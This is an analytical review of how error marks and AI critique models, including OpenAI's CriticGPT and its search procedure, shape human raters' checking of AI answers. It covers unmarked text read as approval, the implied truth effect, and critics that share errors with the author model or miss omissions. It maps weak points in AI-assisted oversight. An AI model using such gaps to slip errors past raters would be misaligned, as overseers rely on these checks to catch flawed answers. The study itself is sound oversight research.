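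The San Mateo Daily Journal reported total errors for the 33 undergraduates in the sample. Without the software, students with higher verbal scores made an average of five errors and those with lower scores made 12.3. With it, they made 16 and 17, respectively. These totals combine the three types of error, so they don't measure how many unmarked errors the students missed. The averages with the software also exceed the 15 test items in the letter, so they probably include mistakes that students introduced while editing.

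This experiment gives the clearest support among the text and code experiments for the claim that marks reduce checking elsewhere. Both groups had the same five unmarked errors, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the result. Neither can a general reluctance to edit, because students with the software on changed more of the correct text. They seem to have relied on the underlining to decide both what to change and what to leave alone.

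The test was small, however, with only five unmarked errors and about 16 students per group once the 65 were divided by verbal score as well as by software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes similar behaviour in research on aviation and task monitoring, where people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. It adds that the size of this effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

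O'Rourke and colleagues write that remarkably few studies have examined how effectively writers use spell checkers. In their experiment, 18 students with dyslexia and 18 without wrote two short essays in Word, one with the spell checker on and one with it off. With it on, both groups left almost no misspelled words, and the overall quality of the essays did not change. This is reassuring for people writing their own text, but an overall quality score may not reflect a few missed errors, and a rater's job is closer to proofreading someone else's letter than to writing an essay.

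No one appears to have repeated the 2005 experiment with writing tools based on language models, which should catch many errors that a dictionary can't.

### Translators who noticed the misses

Sarti and colleagues' 2025 experiment on correcting machine translations is a more recent but less direct comparison. They recorded every keystroke, which shows how much of the editing took place outside the highlights. When the highlights came from an automatic system, between 64 and 79 percent of the text that translators changed was unhighlighted.

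The highlights did not reliably save time either. After the main task, the same translators corrected further texts without highlights. Compared with their speed on those texts, two-thirds of those who had worked with highlights had been up to twice as slow with them on medical abstracts, and two-thirds had been up to three times as fast with them on social media posts. The researchers suggest that people check terminology when errors of meaning are highlighted in medical texts, but can quickly fix highlighted errors of style in casual posts.

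Some translators said missed errors had led them to start "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence". Users of alarms react the same way to failures they notice. These translators could notice the missed errors because they had to correct the whole text. The students with the spell checker also had to correct the whole text, but a word like "role" is easy to read past, so few of them would have known that the software had missed anything.

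### Separating neglect from harder errors

When an experiment compares marked and unmarked errors within one group of raters, researchers cannot tell whether raters missed the unmarked errors because they neglected unmarked passages or because those errors were harder to find. A control group without marks solves this problem if the researchers assign people at random and report the unmarked errors separately. The proofreading experiment, Spadini and colleagues' code review experiment, and Zouhar and colleagues' translation experiment all had such a comparison.

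These three experiments conflict. With marks, students missed more unmarked errors, developers missed about as many, and translators missed fewer. The difference may depend on how obvious the errors were. Raters could spot the glaring errors that Zouhar and colleagues inserted even while skimming. Finding a wrong date or a swapped homophone takes a proper reading, so raters who neglect unmarked text would be more likely to miss these errors. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has varied how obvious the errors are while keeping the marks the same.

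A stronger design would rotate the marks so that some raters saw a given error marked, others saw it unmarked on a page with marks elsewhere, and a third group saw it on a page with no marks. Every rate in the detection formula would then come from the same errors. Khojah and colleagues rotated their AI labels in a similar way, but they measured reviewers' gaze, not the faults they found.

A drawback of rotation is that researchers have to choose which errors the marker misses. Real markers tend to miss particular kinds of error, and raters who use one for weeks may learn to look for those kinds. A test with a real marker would therefore still be necessary, with a control group to show how hard the missed errors were to find.

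In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54 percent of developers said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues in half or more of their reviews, the most common complaint. Developers who expect such misses may keep reading the rest of the code, as some of the translators did. However, the survey only measured opinions of the tools, so it would take an experiment to show whether expecting misses changes how developers read.

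## Reading the absence of a mark as approval

A proofreader may leave "role-out" in a business letter because they skimmed past it, or because they briefly doubted it but let it stand when the spell checker had not underlined it. A count of missed errors does not show which happened.

An interface can counter skimming by getting raters to read the unmarked text. But raters who trust that text because it is unmarked may read every line and still let errors through, as Alberdi and colleagues suspected of some of their film readers.

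Experimenters can isolate trust by requiring a verdict on every item, then comparing how much people believe the unmarked items with how much others believe the same items when nothing is marked. Psychologists have done this with warnings on news headlines.

### Compliance and reliance

The distinction between compliance and reliance grew out of experiments such as *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which people did not make the best use of a warning system, whether or not its warnings were valid. Meyer (2004) developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, using the example of a cockpit system that warns of carburettor ice, which can make the engine fail. A pilot who relies on the system does not check for ice when no warning appears.

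Raters who rely on the absence of a mark are therefore making an inference. They reason roughly that the marker has processed the whole answer and marks passages that look wrong, so an unmarked passage is probably right. This reasoning is sound, and any mistake lies in how much confidence they draw from it.

How much raters should trust unmarked text depends mainly on the marker's recall, the share of errors it flags. But raters rarely notice a missed error, so their opinion of a marker probably rests mostly on its false flags. Later experiments with alarms found that false alarms affect how much people trust an alarm's silence, as well as how they respond when it sounds. Suppose an answer contains ten errors. A marker that flags only the three most obvious will seem faultless, because every mark a rater checks will be correct. A marker that flags nine but adds a dozen false flags will seem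 careless. Raters may then feel safer with the first marker's unmarked text, which contains seven errors, than with the second's, which contains one.

### How much trust unmarked text deserves

In a hypothetical example, an answer has 100 passages, 10 of which contain an error. The marker has a recall of 0.6 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct passages, so on average it marks 6 errors and 4.5 correct passages. The remaining 89.5 unmarked passages contain 4 errors, an error rate of about 4.5 percent, compared with 10 percent in the whole answer.

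In general, if p is the share of passages that contain an error, r is marker recall and f is the share of correct passages that the marker flags, then:

error rate in unmarked text = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table keeps the 10 errors and the 5 percent false-flag rate and changes only the recall.

| Marker recall | Passages marked | Errors left unmarked | Error rate in unmarked text |
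|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 7 | 7.6% |
| 0.6 | 10.5 | 4 | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 13.5 | 1 | 1.2% |

In every row, readers can justifiably place some extra trust in an unmarked passage, because it is less likely to contain an error than it was before marking. At a recall of 0.6, it is a little less than half as likely. But the unmarked passages still contain four errors, and a reader usually needs more than one passage to be right. Someone who relies on ten unmarked passages chosen at random has about a 38 percent chance of encountering at least one error. Without marks, the chance would be about 67 percent.

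The same figures show when it makes sense to check less. If a check always finds the error, a passage is worth checking when the harm of a missed error, divided by the effort of a check, is greater than one divided by the error rate. The harm must be more than 10 times the effort before marking, and more than about 22 times the effort for text left unmarked afterwards. A rater of casual chat might reasonably leave unmarked text unchecked, but a rater of medical advice should not.

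Raters may also misread a page with many marks. Suppose 30 of the 100 passages contain errors and the marker is the same. It marks 21.5 passages and leaves 12 errors among the other 78.5, an error rate of about 15 percent. With a recall of 0.6, the marker misses two errors for every three it finds, so the unmarked passages in a heavily marked answer deserve less trust than those in a lightly marked one. A rater could easily conclude the opposite, because so many marks look like the result of a thorough check.

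### Warnings on some headlines

Social media companies faced a similar problem when they began to label false news stories. Fact-checkers can check only a fraction of what people post, so they may have approved a headline with no warning or never seen it. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Implied Truth Effect* that readers partly assume unmarked headlines have been approved, and that warnings on some false headlines therefore make the unmarked ones more believable.

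They supported this with a formal model in which a reader updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. A simple version needs three numbers: the reader's initial belief that the headline is true (b), the chance that fact-checkers have checked it (q), and the chance that they get it wrong if they do (e). A true headline escapes a warning with probability 1 − qe, and a false one with probability 1 − q(1 − e). The reader's belief after seeing no warning is then:

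b(1 − qe) / [b(1 − qe) + (1 − b)(1 − q(1 − e))]

The reader's belief in an unmarked headline is higher than b as long as fact-checkers are right more often than wrong. With invented values of b = 0.5 and e = 0.05, belief rises to 0.55 if the reader thinks fact-checkers check a fifth of all headlines, and to 0.80 if the reader thinks they check four-fifths. The calculation is the same as for unmarked passages, with q(1 − e) as the recall and qe as the false-flag rate. A perfectly rational reader will therefore show the effect, but needs a realistic idea of how many headlines fact-checkers check.

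In their first study, 5,271 Americans recruited through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk each rated 24 headlines, 12 true and 12 false, on a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate". A control group saw no warnings. The other group saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. The researchers varied which set of six was labelled, so the same headline appeared with a warning for some people and without one for others.

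The warnings modestly lowered belief in the headlines that carried them, but they also raised belief in the headlines without them, both true and false. Skimming or skipping can't easily explain the rise, because everyone had to rate every headline and headlines are too short to skim as people skim a long answer. The rise is good evidence that a warning on one item can increase trust in another.

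The effect was smaller than that of the warnings. 1Cademy's *The implied truth effect*, a set of study notes, puts it at almost a third the size. If that second-hand figure is right, warnings on a quarter of all false headlines would leave total belief in false headlines unchanged, because the drop in belief in each warned headline would cancel the rise in three unwarned ones. With fewer warnings, total belief would rise. This assumes that the effect stays the same size when warnings are rare. The Bayesian model predicts that it shrinks as readers expect fewer checks, so the break-even point is probably lower.

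Some of the rise in belief was justified. Half of the 24 headlines were false, but only six of the 18 headlines without warnings were. A participant who knew this should have raised their estimated chance that an unwarned headline was true from one half to two-thirds. Under the definition of unwarranted trust used for raters, only belief above two-thirds would count. Participants could not have worked out how much more to believe unwarned headlines, because they did not know how many of the false headlines had warnings. Raters who don't know a marker's recall likewise can't work out how much more to trust unmarked passages.

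### Labels for the items that passed

As a remedy, Pennycook and colleagues proposed labeling verified true headlines as well as false ones. Under the model, this removes the effect completely. If fact-checkers are equally likely to check true and false headlines, both kinds are equally likely to go unlabeled, so a missing label gives the reader no reason to change their mind.

A second study tested the remedy of labelling true headlines as well as false ones. It asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing on social media. One group saw no labels, one saw "FALSE" on some of the false headlines, and one also saw "TRUE" on some of the true ones. With "FALSE" labels alone, people were more willing to share the unlabelled headlines, and 1Cademy again gives the size of this increase as about a third of the warning effect. Adding the "TRUE" labels eliminated the increase and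 slightly reversed it. A substantial share of the people who saw only "FALSE" labels said they thought the unlabelled headlines had passed a check, and far fewer said so when both labels were used. This supports the idea that people read a missing warning as approval.

The remedy does not carry over easily to AI markers. A headline may be unlabelled because nobody has checked it, but an AI marker normally processes the whole answer, and its unmarked passages include errors that it failed to recognise. If the marker ticked everything it did not flag, it would tick all four missed errors in the invented example. Ticks would help only if the marker had to meet a stricter test before giving one, such as finding a matching statement in a reliable source, and left every other unflagged passage blank. Raters would then see flagged, ticked and blank passages, and could treat the blank ones as unchecked.

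### Errors that the model repeats

The calculations so far have assumed that markers miss errors at random, but the misses follow a pattern when markers work by consistency. Zhang and colleagues warn that relying on unhighlighted text is most dangerous when a model makes errors confidently, and the way they label their training data shows why.

Their procedure compares each claim with 20 other answers from the same model. The claim's uncertainty score is the number of answers that contradict it divided by the number that take a position on it.

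Suppose the original answer dates Marie Curie's physics prize to 1901, and 13 of the 20 further answers give 1903 while 7 repeat 1901. The score is 13/20, or 0.65, high enough for an interface to mark the date. Now suppose the model writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and all 20 answers repeat it. The score is 0, the same as for a fact the model has right. Answers that don't mention a claim are not counted, so a claim that only two of the 20 answers mention also scores 0 if both agree with it.

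The score therefore measures whether the model would make the claim again. Zhang and colleagues found the same thing when they audited 45 marked claims that were correct. In 40 of them, the model's answers had contradicted each other. The model's answers agree on an unmarked claim, but a reader is likely to assume that somebody has checked it against the facts.

Marking more text would help only up to a point. Of the 2,000 claims that human annotators checked, 1,562 had scores below 0.2, and 5.8 percent of those were wrong. An interface that marked every claim with a score of 0.2 or more would therefore leave about 91 errors unmarked, a quarter of all the errors the annotators found. Zhang and colleagues' advice on choosing a threshold is too optimistic. They say that marking every claim with a score of 0.4 or more leaves text with a 5.8 percent error rate, but that is the rate for claims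 below 0.2. Their own counts give about 8 percent for all claims below 0.4.

The finished tool does not need the 20 extra answers, because it predicts the score from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while writing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these may contain signs of doubt that never appear in the text. Even if they do, training did little to teach the tool to use them, because the training scores counted a confidently repeated error as certain.

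The tool catches many of the errors identified by the human judgments but also misses many. If the interface marks the 20 percent of claims that the tool scores as most uncertain, 10.5 percent of the unmarked claims are wrong, compared with 18.6 percent of all claims. A perfect marker would have caught every error by marking 19 percent of the claims. The average answer in the data has about 15 claims, so about 12 would stay unmarked, and a little more than one of those would be wrong. Even among the 40 percent of claims with the lowest uncertainty scores, 6.3 percent were wrong.

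Zhang and colleagues recommend that interfaces avoid any visual convention that implies someone has verified the unflagged text. They did not test how people respond to their highlights, so the warning is based on reasoning about readers. The headline studies make that reasoning more plausible.

### Highlights that link an answer to the question

With support marks, the greater risk lies in the marked text itself. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) studied this in *HoT* using Highlighted Chain of Thought, a way of prompting a language model to show where its facts come from. The model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then reasons step by step, putting matching tags around the places where it uses those facts. The interface turns the tags into coloured highlights, so a reader can trace a number in the answer back to the question.

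For their user study, Nguyen and colleagues chose 120 highlighted answers, half of them wrong. Half were solutions to arithmetic word problems, and half were answers to questions about a passage. They made a second version of each answer by removing the highlights, then randomly assigned 63 students to see answers with or without them. Each student judged ten answers as correct or incorrect, with two minutes per answer and no scratch paper or outside sources.

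| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers judged correct | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers judged wrong | 55% | 72% |

With highlights, students took about a quarter less time but accepted 45 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 28 percent without highlights. Scores varied widely between students, and each group had about 30 people, so the improvement on correct answers could easily be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the worse results on wrong answers. Converting the averages to d′, a measure of how well students told correct answers from wrong ones, gives about 1.4 without highlights and 1.1 with them. Students with highlights were readier to accept answers and, it seems, slightly worse at judging them.

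The researchers recorded a verdict of "incorrect" when a student ran out of time, which may have exaggerated the gap. Students without highlights were slower and may have run out of time more often. That would have raised their score on wrong answers and lowered it on correct ones, even if they checked no more carefully.

In two of the wrong answers that students accepted, the highlights did not reveal the error. One question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the last quarter of an American football game. The passage mentioned three, but the model highlighted only two and answered "two". A student who followed the highlights would have found both and had no reason to search the rest of the passage for a third. In the other case, the model took the right numbers from the question but calculated 17 times 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. The highlights correctly showed where the numbers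 came from, but not whether the multiplication was right.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve people's accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points, because language models are usually right. They multiply the share of correct answers by people's accuracy on correct answers, do the same for wrong answers, and add the two. Part of the estimated gain comes from the prompting method making the models' answers right more often, rather than from how people read them. Based on the user-study figures alone, highlights help only when the model is right more than about 75 percent of the time. On a set of questions about spatial relations, where the models were right less often than that, the researchers estimate that highlights would lower people's accuracy by about 2 points.

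Raters' average accuracy is also a poor guide to what happens in training, because a wrong answer that raters accept can end up rewarded. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, then based on the user-study figures, 5.6 percent of the answers people accept would be wrong with highlights and 3.8 percent without them, even though raters would be more accurate overall with highlights.

### Passages, explanations and full documents

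Another way to help people check an answer is to show them evidence from outside it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms of help for people checking facts that an AI model had extracted from news articles about threatened animals. Each of 162 online participants judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what its main finding was. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. The researchers produced these by asking the model for plausible but false versions, then editing them to match the style of the correct ones.

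One group had the full article as a PDF, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and a third saw an explanation from a language model. The table shows the average results. The last two rows are estimates calculated from overall accuracy and acceptance, assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
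|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Workload, from 0 to 20 | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong (estimate) | 11% | 9% | 21% |

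People who read explanations caught only about half as many wrong answers as the other groups. This did not show in overall accuracy because they also accepted nearly all the correct ones. Neither overall accuracy nor confidence differed significantly between the groups, and people worked fastest with explanations, so explanations would have looked like the best choice on those figures alone. Estimated d′ was between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups, so the explanations seem to have made people much more willing to accept an answer without greatly changing how well they could tell a right one from a wrong one.

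This looks more like trust than skimming, because the researchers excluded articles where a participant had left most of the supporting information unopened, and replaced participants who did so repeatedly. The remaining participants had at least opened the explanations, although some may have read them quickly.

The instructions also encouraged trust by describing the explanation as the work of "a different AI" that would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The researchers had actually prompted the model to justify the answer, and it objected to only some of the wrong answers. Participants were therefore told directly that a check had taken place, whereas readers of a partly marked page have to infer it.

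Participants rated the explanations as no more trustworthy than the passages or the full article. The extra trust went to the AI that had written the answers. Across all participants, those who trusted that AI more also accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. It is unclear whether trust led to acceptance or the reverse, because participants rated their trust at the end, and someone who had accepted most of the answers might conclude that the AI was good. Irons and colleagues think trust and acceptance may reinforce each other.

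They explain the contrast with passages with research on automation, where systems that gather information tend to help people, while systems that recommend a decision make people less likely to catch errors. A simpler reason is that a passage comes from the source, so it may contradict a wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues' highlights connect the answer to the question, and a wrong answer can have many such connections.

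When the answer was a simple fact, such as a location, the form of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people given explanations were significantly less accurate than people given the full article. People given passages were also less accurate than the full-article group, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

People shown passages also accepted too few answers, 65 percent when about 70 percent were right, most clearly for lists and summaries. Irons and colleagues speculate that people preferred to reject an answer when the three paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm it. If so, they took missing support as a sign of error, whereas readers of the headlines took a missing warning as a sign of accuracy.

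## Marks produced by AI critique models

OpenAI's first critics, AI models that comment on suspected errors in an answer, wrote free-form comments on summaries. Its later critics attached their comments to quoted passages of code.

### Saunders and colleagues' comments on summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to imitate critiques written by human labellers. The models criticised short summaries that answered questions about longer passages. One passage was a story about a king who turns out to be Steve, the character from the video game Minecraft. When asked about the setting, a model described a medieval kingdom, and the critique said the answer should have mentioned the video game. The critique quoted nothing because the fault was an omission. Most of the models' critiques were also about missing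 content.

In the main experiment, labellers wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some worked alone. Others saw eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful they were. These labellers could click a button to adopt a critique and then edit it. Some of the summaries came from a model, some from people working honestly, and some from people who deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot.

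| | Without the model's critiques | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries that drew at least one critique | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid (misleading summaries) | 73% | 71% |

Labellers with assistance found about 50 percent more flaws overall in roughly the same time. They edited only 15.3 percent of the critiques they adopted, which could suggest they accepted them without much thought. But the people who had written the misleading summaries judged almost the same share of critiques valid whether or not the labellers had assistance.

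Assisted labellers adopted about as many of the model's critiques as unassisted labellers wrote in total, so they must have written only about half that number themselves. They may have neglected to look for flaws on their own, or the model may have listed the flaws they would have named anyway. The code review experiment, in which developers started from ChatGPT's review, left the same question open. Saunders and colleagues did not report separate results for the deliberate flaws that the model's critiques missed. They did release the critiques, the labellers' responses and the deliberate flaws, so other researchers could still compare assisted and unassisted labellers on the missed ones.

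The models also seemed to detect more flaws than they could explain. Saunders and colleagues trained them both to judge whether an answer was flawed and to write critiques, and found no clear sign that critique writing was catching up with this judgement as the models got larger. A model may therefore fail to write a useful critique of a summary that it would rate as flawed.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

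*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, which attaches each comment to a quotation from the answer. OpenAI trained it with RLHF, as it did ChatGPT, so the company needed people to compare critiques, which is difficult if they cannot tell what a critique has missed. The researchers therefore asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule.

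Each contractor then ranked three AI critiques and their own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique named the inserted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it contained trivial complaints or invented bugs. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their overall rankings, then trained the critic to score well on it. Knowing the bug in advance made the contractors' rankings agree more. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on OpenAI's automated tests.

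The contractors were in effect working with seeded errors, so they knew what a good critique should contain. But the critic learns to find the kinds of bug that people think of inserting. McAleese and colleagues report that the trained critic learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. Its misses are therefore systematic, and a rater who works with it for weeks will repeatedly see the same types of error go unmarked.

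### The bonus for each highlight

A critic that makes more complaints catches more bugs but also invents more. OpenAI controlled the balance with a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which runs each time the critic reviews an answer:

1. The program forces the critic to begin by quoting part of the answer, and generates four versions of the critique.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best two.
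3. The program makes the critic add another quotation to each of these, again in four versions.
4. It repeats the scoring and extension until it has completed four rounds. The first round gives four critiques and the other three give eight each, or 28 in total.
5. From all 28, it chooses the critique with the highest value of the following sum.

reward score + (bonus × number of highlights)

In an invented example, one critique has two highlights and a reward score of 1.0, while a longer one has five highlights and a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per highlight, the short critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9, but raising the bonus to 0.3 puts the longer one ahead, 1.9 to 1.6. Raising the bonus works much like lowering the threshold for uncertainty shading. OpenAI tried four settings, which gave between two and five highlights on average, and for most of its results used the one that gave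 about four.

A setting that produces fewer false flags also leaves more real bugs unmarked, and nobody knows which setting is best for raters. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would collect training data separately at every setting, which would cost too much.

Since every candidate starts with a forced quotation, the search on its own always returns at least one highlight, even for perfect code. A highlight is therefore weak evidence of whether the answer as a whole is faulty. In the published sample about restricting file access to a safe directory, CriticGPT's first comment identifies a real security hole. In two further comments, it criticizes the program for opening files only for reading and for printing error messages. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that these two comments overstate the problem. A rater would have to discount them and still take the first one seriously.

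### What raters did with pre-filled critiques

OpenAI tested CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and look up documentation, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. In the assisted condition, the response form already contained CriticGPT's critique.

Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones. Other contractors then compared the results without knowing who had written them. The comparisons used code in which an earlier rater had found a clear bug.

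| | Serious problems covered | Trivial or invented problems |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More than a contractor alone | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | More than a contractor alone, about as many as CriticGPT | Between the two |

The judges preferred critiques by contractors using CriticGPT to those by unassisted contractors in 60 percent of comparisons. OpenAI's statement that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time" is based on this figure, which reflects a second person's preference between critiques. CriticGPT alone did slightly better against unassisted contractors, at 63 percent.

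So people mainly removed bad comments. The finding that the team covered no more than the critic might seem to prove that contractors ignored unmarked code, but it doesn't. If the team's total detection equals the critic's recall r, the detection formula gives:

u = r(1 − m)/(1 − r)

As before, m is the share of marked errors that raters report, and u is the share of unmarked ones. Suppose r is 0.8. If contractors kept 95 percent of the correct comments, they found 20 percent of the bugs the critic missed. If they kept 85 percent, they found 60 percent. The same result therefore fits both severe neglect of unmarked bugs and fairly thorough checking. It is also only a rough guide, because the judges rated coverage on a scale and did not count bugs.

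Contractors working without a critique could have served as a comparison, but McAleese and colleagues compared whole critiques and did not report separately on the bugs that CriticGPT missed. The answers were also short, averaging about 300 to 400 tokens in the training data, and four comments on a program of that length leave little code unread. Evaluators could neglect unmarked code more in a long program.

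Neglect of unmarked passages may not yet matter much for the total number of errors found. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did on their own, so its recall may well be high enough that its marks cannot lower that total.

### Answers that one rater had called flawless

In a separate test on mostly non-coding tasks, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without the search step, on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater marked down 6 percent of answers first rated flawless to a similar extent.

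This is good evidence that raters miss serious errors when nothing is marked, and that a critic can direct them to some of those errors. It also suggests that reviewers did not simply accept the critic's marks, since they reported no substantial problem in about three-quarters of the cases.

The two percentages are hard to compare because the 24 percent covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so part of the difference comes from which answers it flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of the flawless answers, reviewers would have marked down 6 percent of all flawless answers (0.25 × 0.24), the same share as without critiques but with a quarter of the reviewing work. If it flagged half, they would have marked down 12 percent. Some reviewers may also have accepted a nonexistent problem from a critique, although reviewers without critiques could have made mistakes too.

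The test gives no information about unmarked text. Reviewers judged the problem the critique raised, and the figures don't show whether they found other problems in the same answer. Nobody in the assisted group rechecked the answers labelled flawless that the critic passed. A developer who used critiques this way would correct some labels and might treat the rest as confirmed.

### Experiments since CriticGPT

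Later experiments examined more closely what persuades raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a Google DeepMind assistant that checks individual sentences in answers from Gemini, Google's language model. The assistant splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed to measure its confidence.

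The assistant judged 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, the assistant was correct only 60.5 percent of the time, and people did better. The researchers gave these 280 sentences to ten groups of raters, one without help and nine with different parts of the assistant's output.

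Raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 86 percent of the time when the assistant was right, compared with 71.3 percent for raters without help. When the assistant was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, and their overall accuracy did not reliably improve. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence were right 79.3 percent of the time when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for raters without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

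A critic's comment is more like the reasoning and verdict than the bare evidence. If the effect carries over to comments, they will help raters confirm real errors but also lead them to accept some that the critic invented. The experiment can't show how raters treat unmarked text, because each rater judged a single sentence that the interface had singled out.

The benefit also depended on the raters' experience. When the researchers returned to the same pool, the raters were more practiced, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Evidence no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Developers who test a critic on new raters may therefore overestimate its value for experienced ones.

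In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In their second experiment, participants judged long answers from GPT-4 and could search the web. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to research its own claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Checking can therefore increase people's trust in a wrong answer, especially if they look mainly for confirmation.

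Critiques may also make raters' scores more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to separate the critique's influence from chance. But developers often collect several ratings per answer so that one person's oversight can show up as a disagreement, and a shared critique could undermine this by leading all the raters to overlook the same thing.

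### Omissions

Marks can only cover text that exists, so they cannot highlight an omission. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in notes that AI software drafts from doctor-patient conversations. Three earlier audits found that 54 to 86 percent of the errors in such notes were omissions. Companies commonly check the notes with a second model, which reads the transcript and the note and looks for problems.

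The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one known error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. The researchers then tested eight versions of an AI judge and counted how often each scored the flawed note lower than the clean one, which would happen half the time by guessing. The judges did so in 79 to 94 percent of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50 to 63 percent of pairs with omissions. When shown one note at a time, as they would be in use, none of the judges flagged incomplete notes reliably more often than perfect ones.

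Fox and colleagues think the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. Rewording the instructions and combining several verdicts did not help much, but listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one did. One version of this method flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the clean ones. Another flagged 24.6 percent, with false alarms on 2.7 percent.

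Even the better version leaves most incomplete notes unflagged. If three in ten notes lacked an important fact, a little more than two in ten of the notes it passed would still lack one, so a doctor would have almost as much reason to check them as before. Both versions also missed omissions when a trace of the missing fact remained. In one note, the examination section no longer recorded a critical finding but the doctor's conclusion still referred to it, and neither version flagged the note.

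People may not share AI critics' weakness at spotting omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors. If raters are similar, they are better placed than the critic to notice missing content, as long as they compare the answer with the question or source themselves. A rater who starts from the critic's marks is looking at text already in the answer, and may never ask what else it should contain.

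Most critiques in the summary experiment were about missing content, which seems to conflict with this. But a short summary almost always leaves something out, and Saunders and colleagues made their model criticise every summary, good or bad. Such a model will often be right about missing content even if it can't tell a complete summary from an incomplete one. Its free-form comments could also describe an omission directly, whereas a critic that must begin with a quotation has to attach the complaint to a nearby sentence. Kasner and colleagues, who study error marking as a method, say that it is poorly suited to omissions and judgements of overall style, and recommend combining it with other kinds of evaluation.

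### Flaws spread over many lines

Some errors involve more than one passage. For example, one function in a program may return a distance in miles while another, fifty lines later, treats the number as kilometres. Each function is correct in isolation. A critique model can quote the first, the second or both, and a rater who checks only the quoted lines may find nothing wrong and delete a correct comment.

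McAleese and colleagues did not investigate errors of this kind. Their evaluation used only the largest block of code in each answer and did not cover programs with several files. Their bug detection figures therefore apply to the errors best suited to highlighting. Errors can spread further in longer answers and larger programs, so a smaller share of them probably fits in a single highlight.

### Errors that the critic shares with the author

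A critic can also miss an error because it makes the same one. OpenAI started CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same trained model. Saunders and colleagues went further and trained a single model to write both summaries and critiques, expecting the critic to detect any mistake that the writer could detect. The same reasoning implies that the critic will miss any mistake the writer can't detect. If the critic and the model that wrote the code both treat a library function's output as sorted when it isn't, nothing would lead the critic to quote the line that depends on that order.

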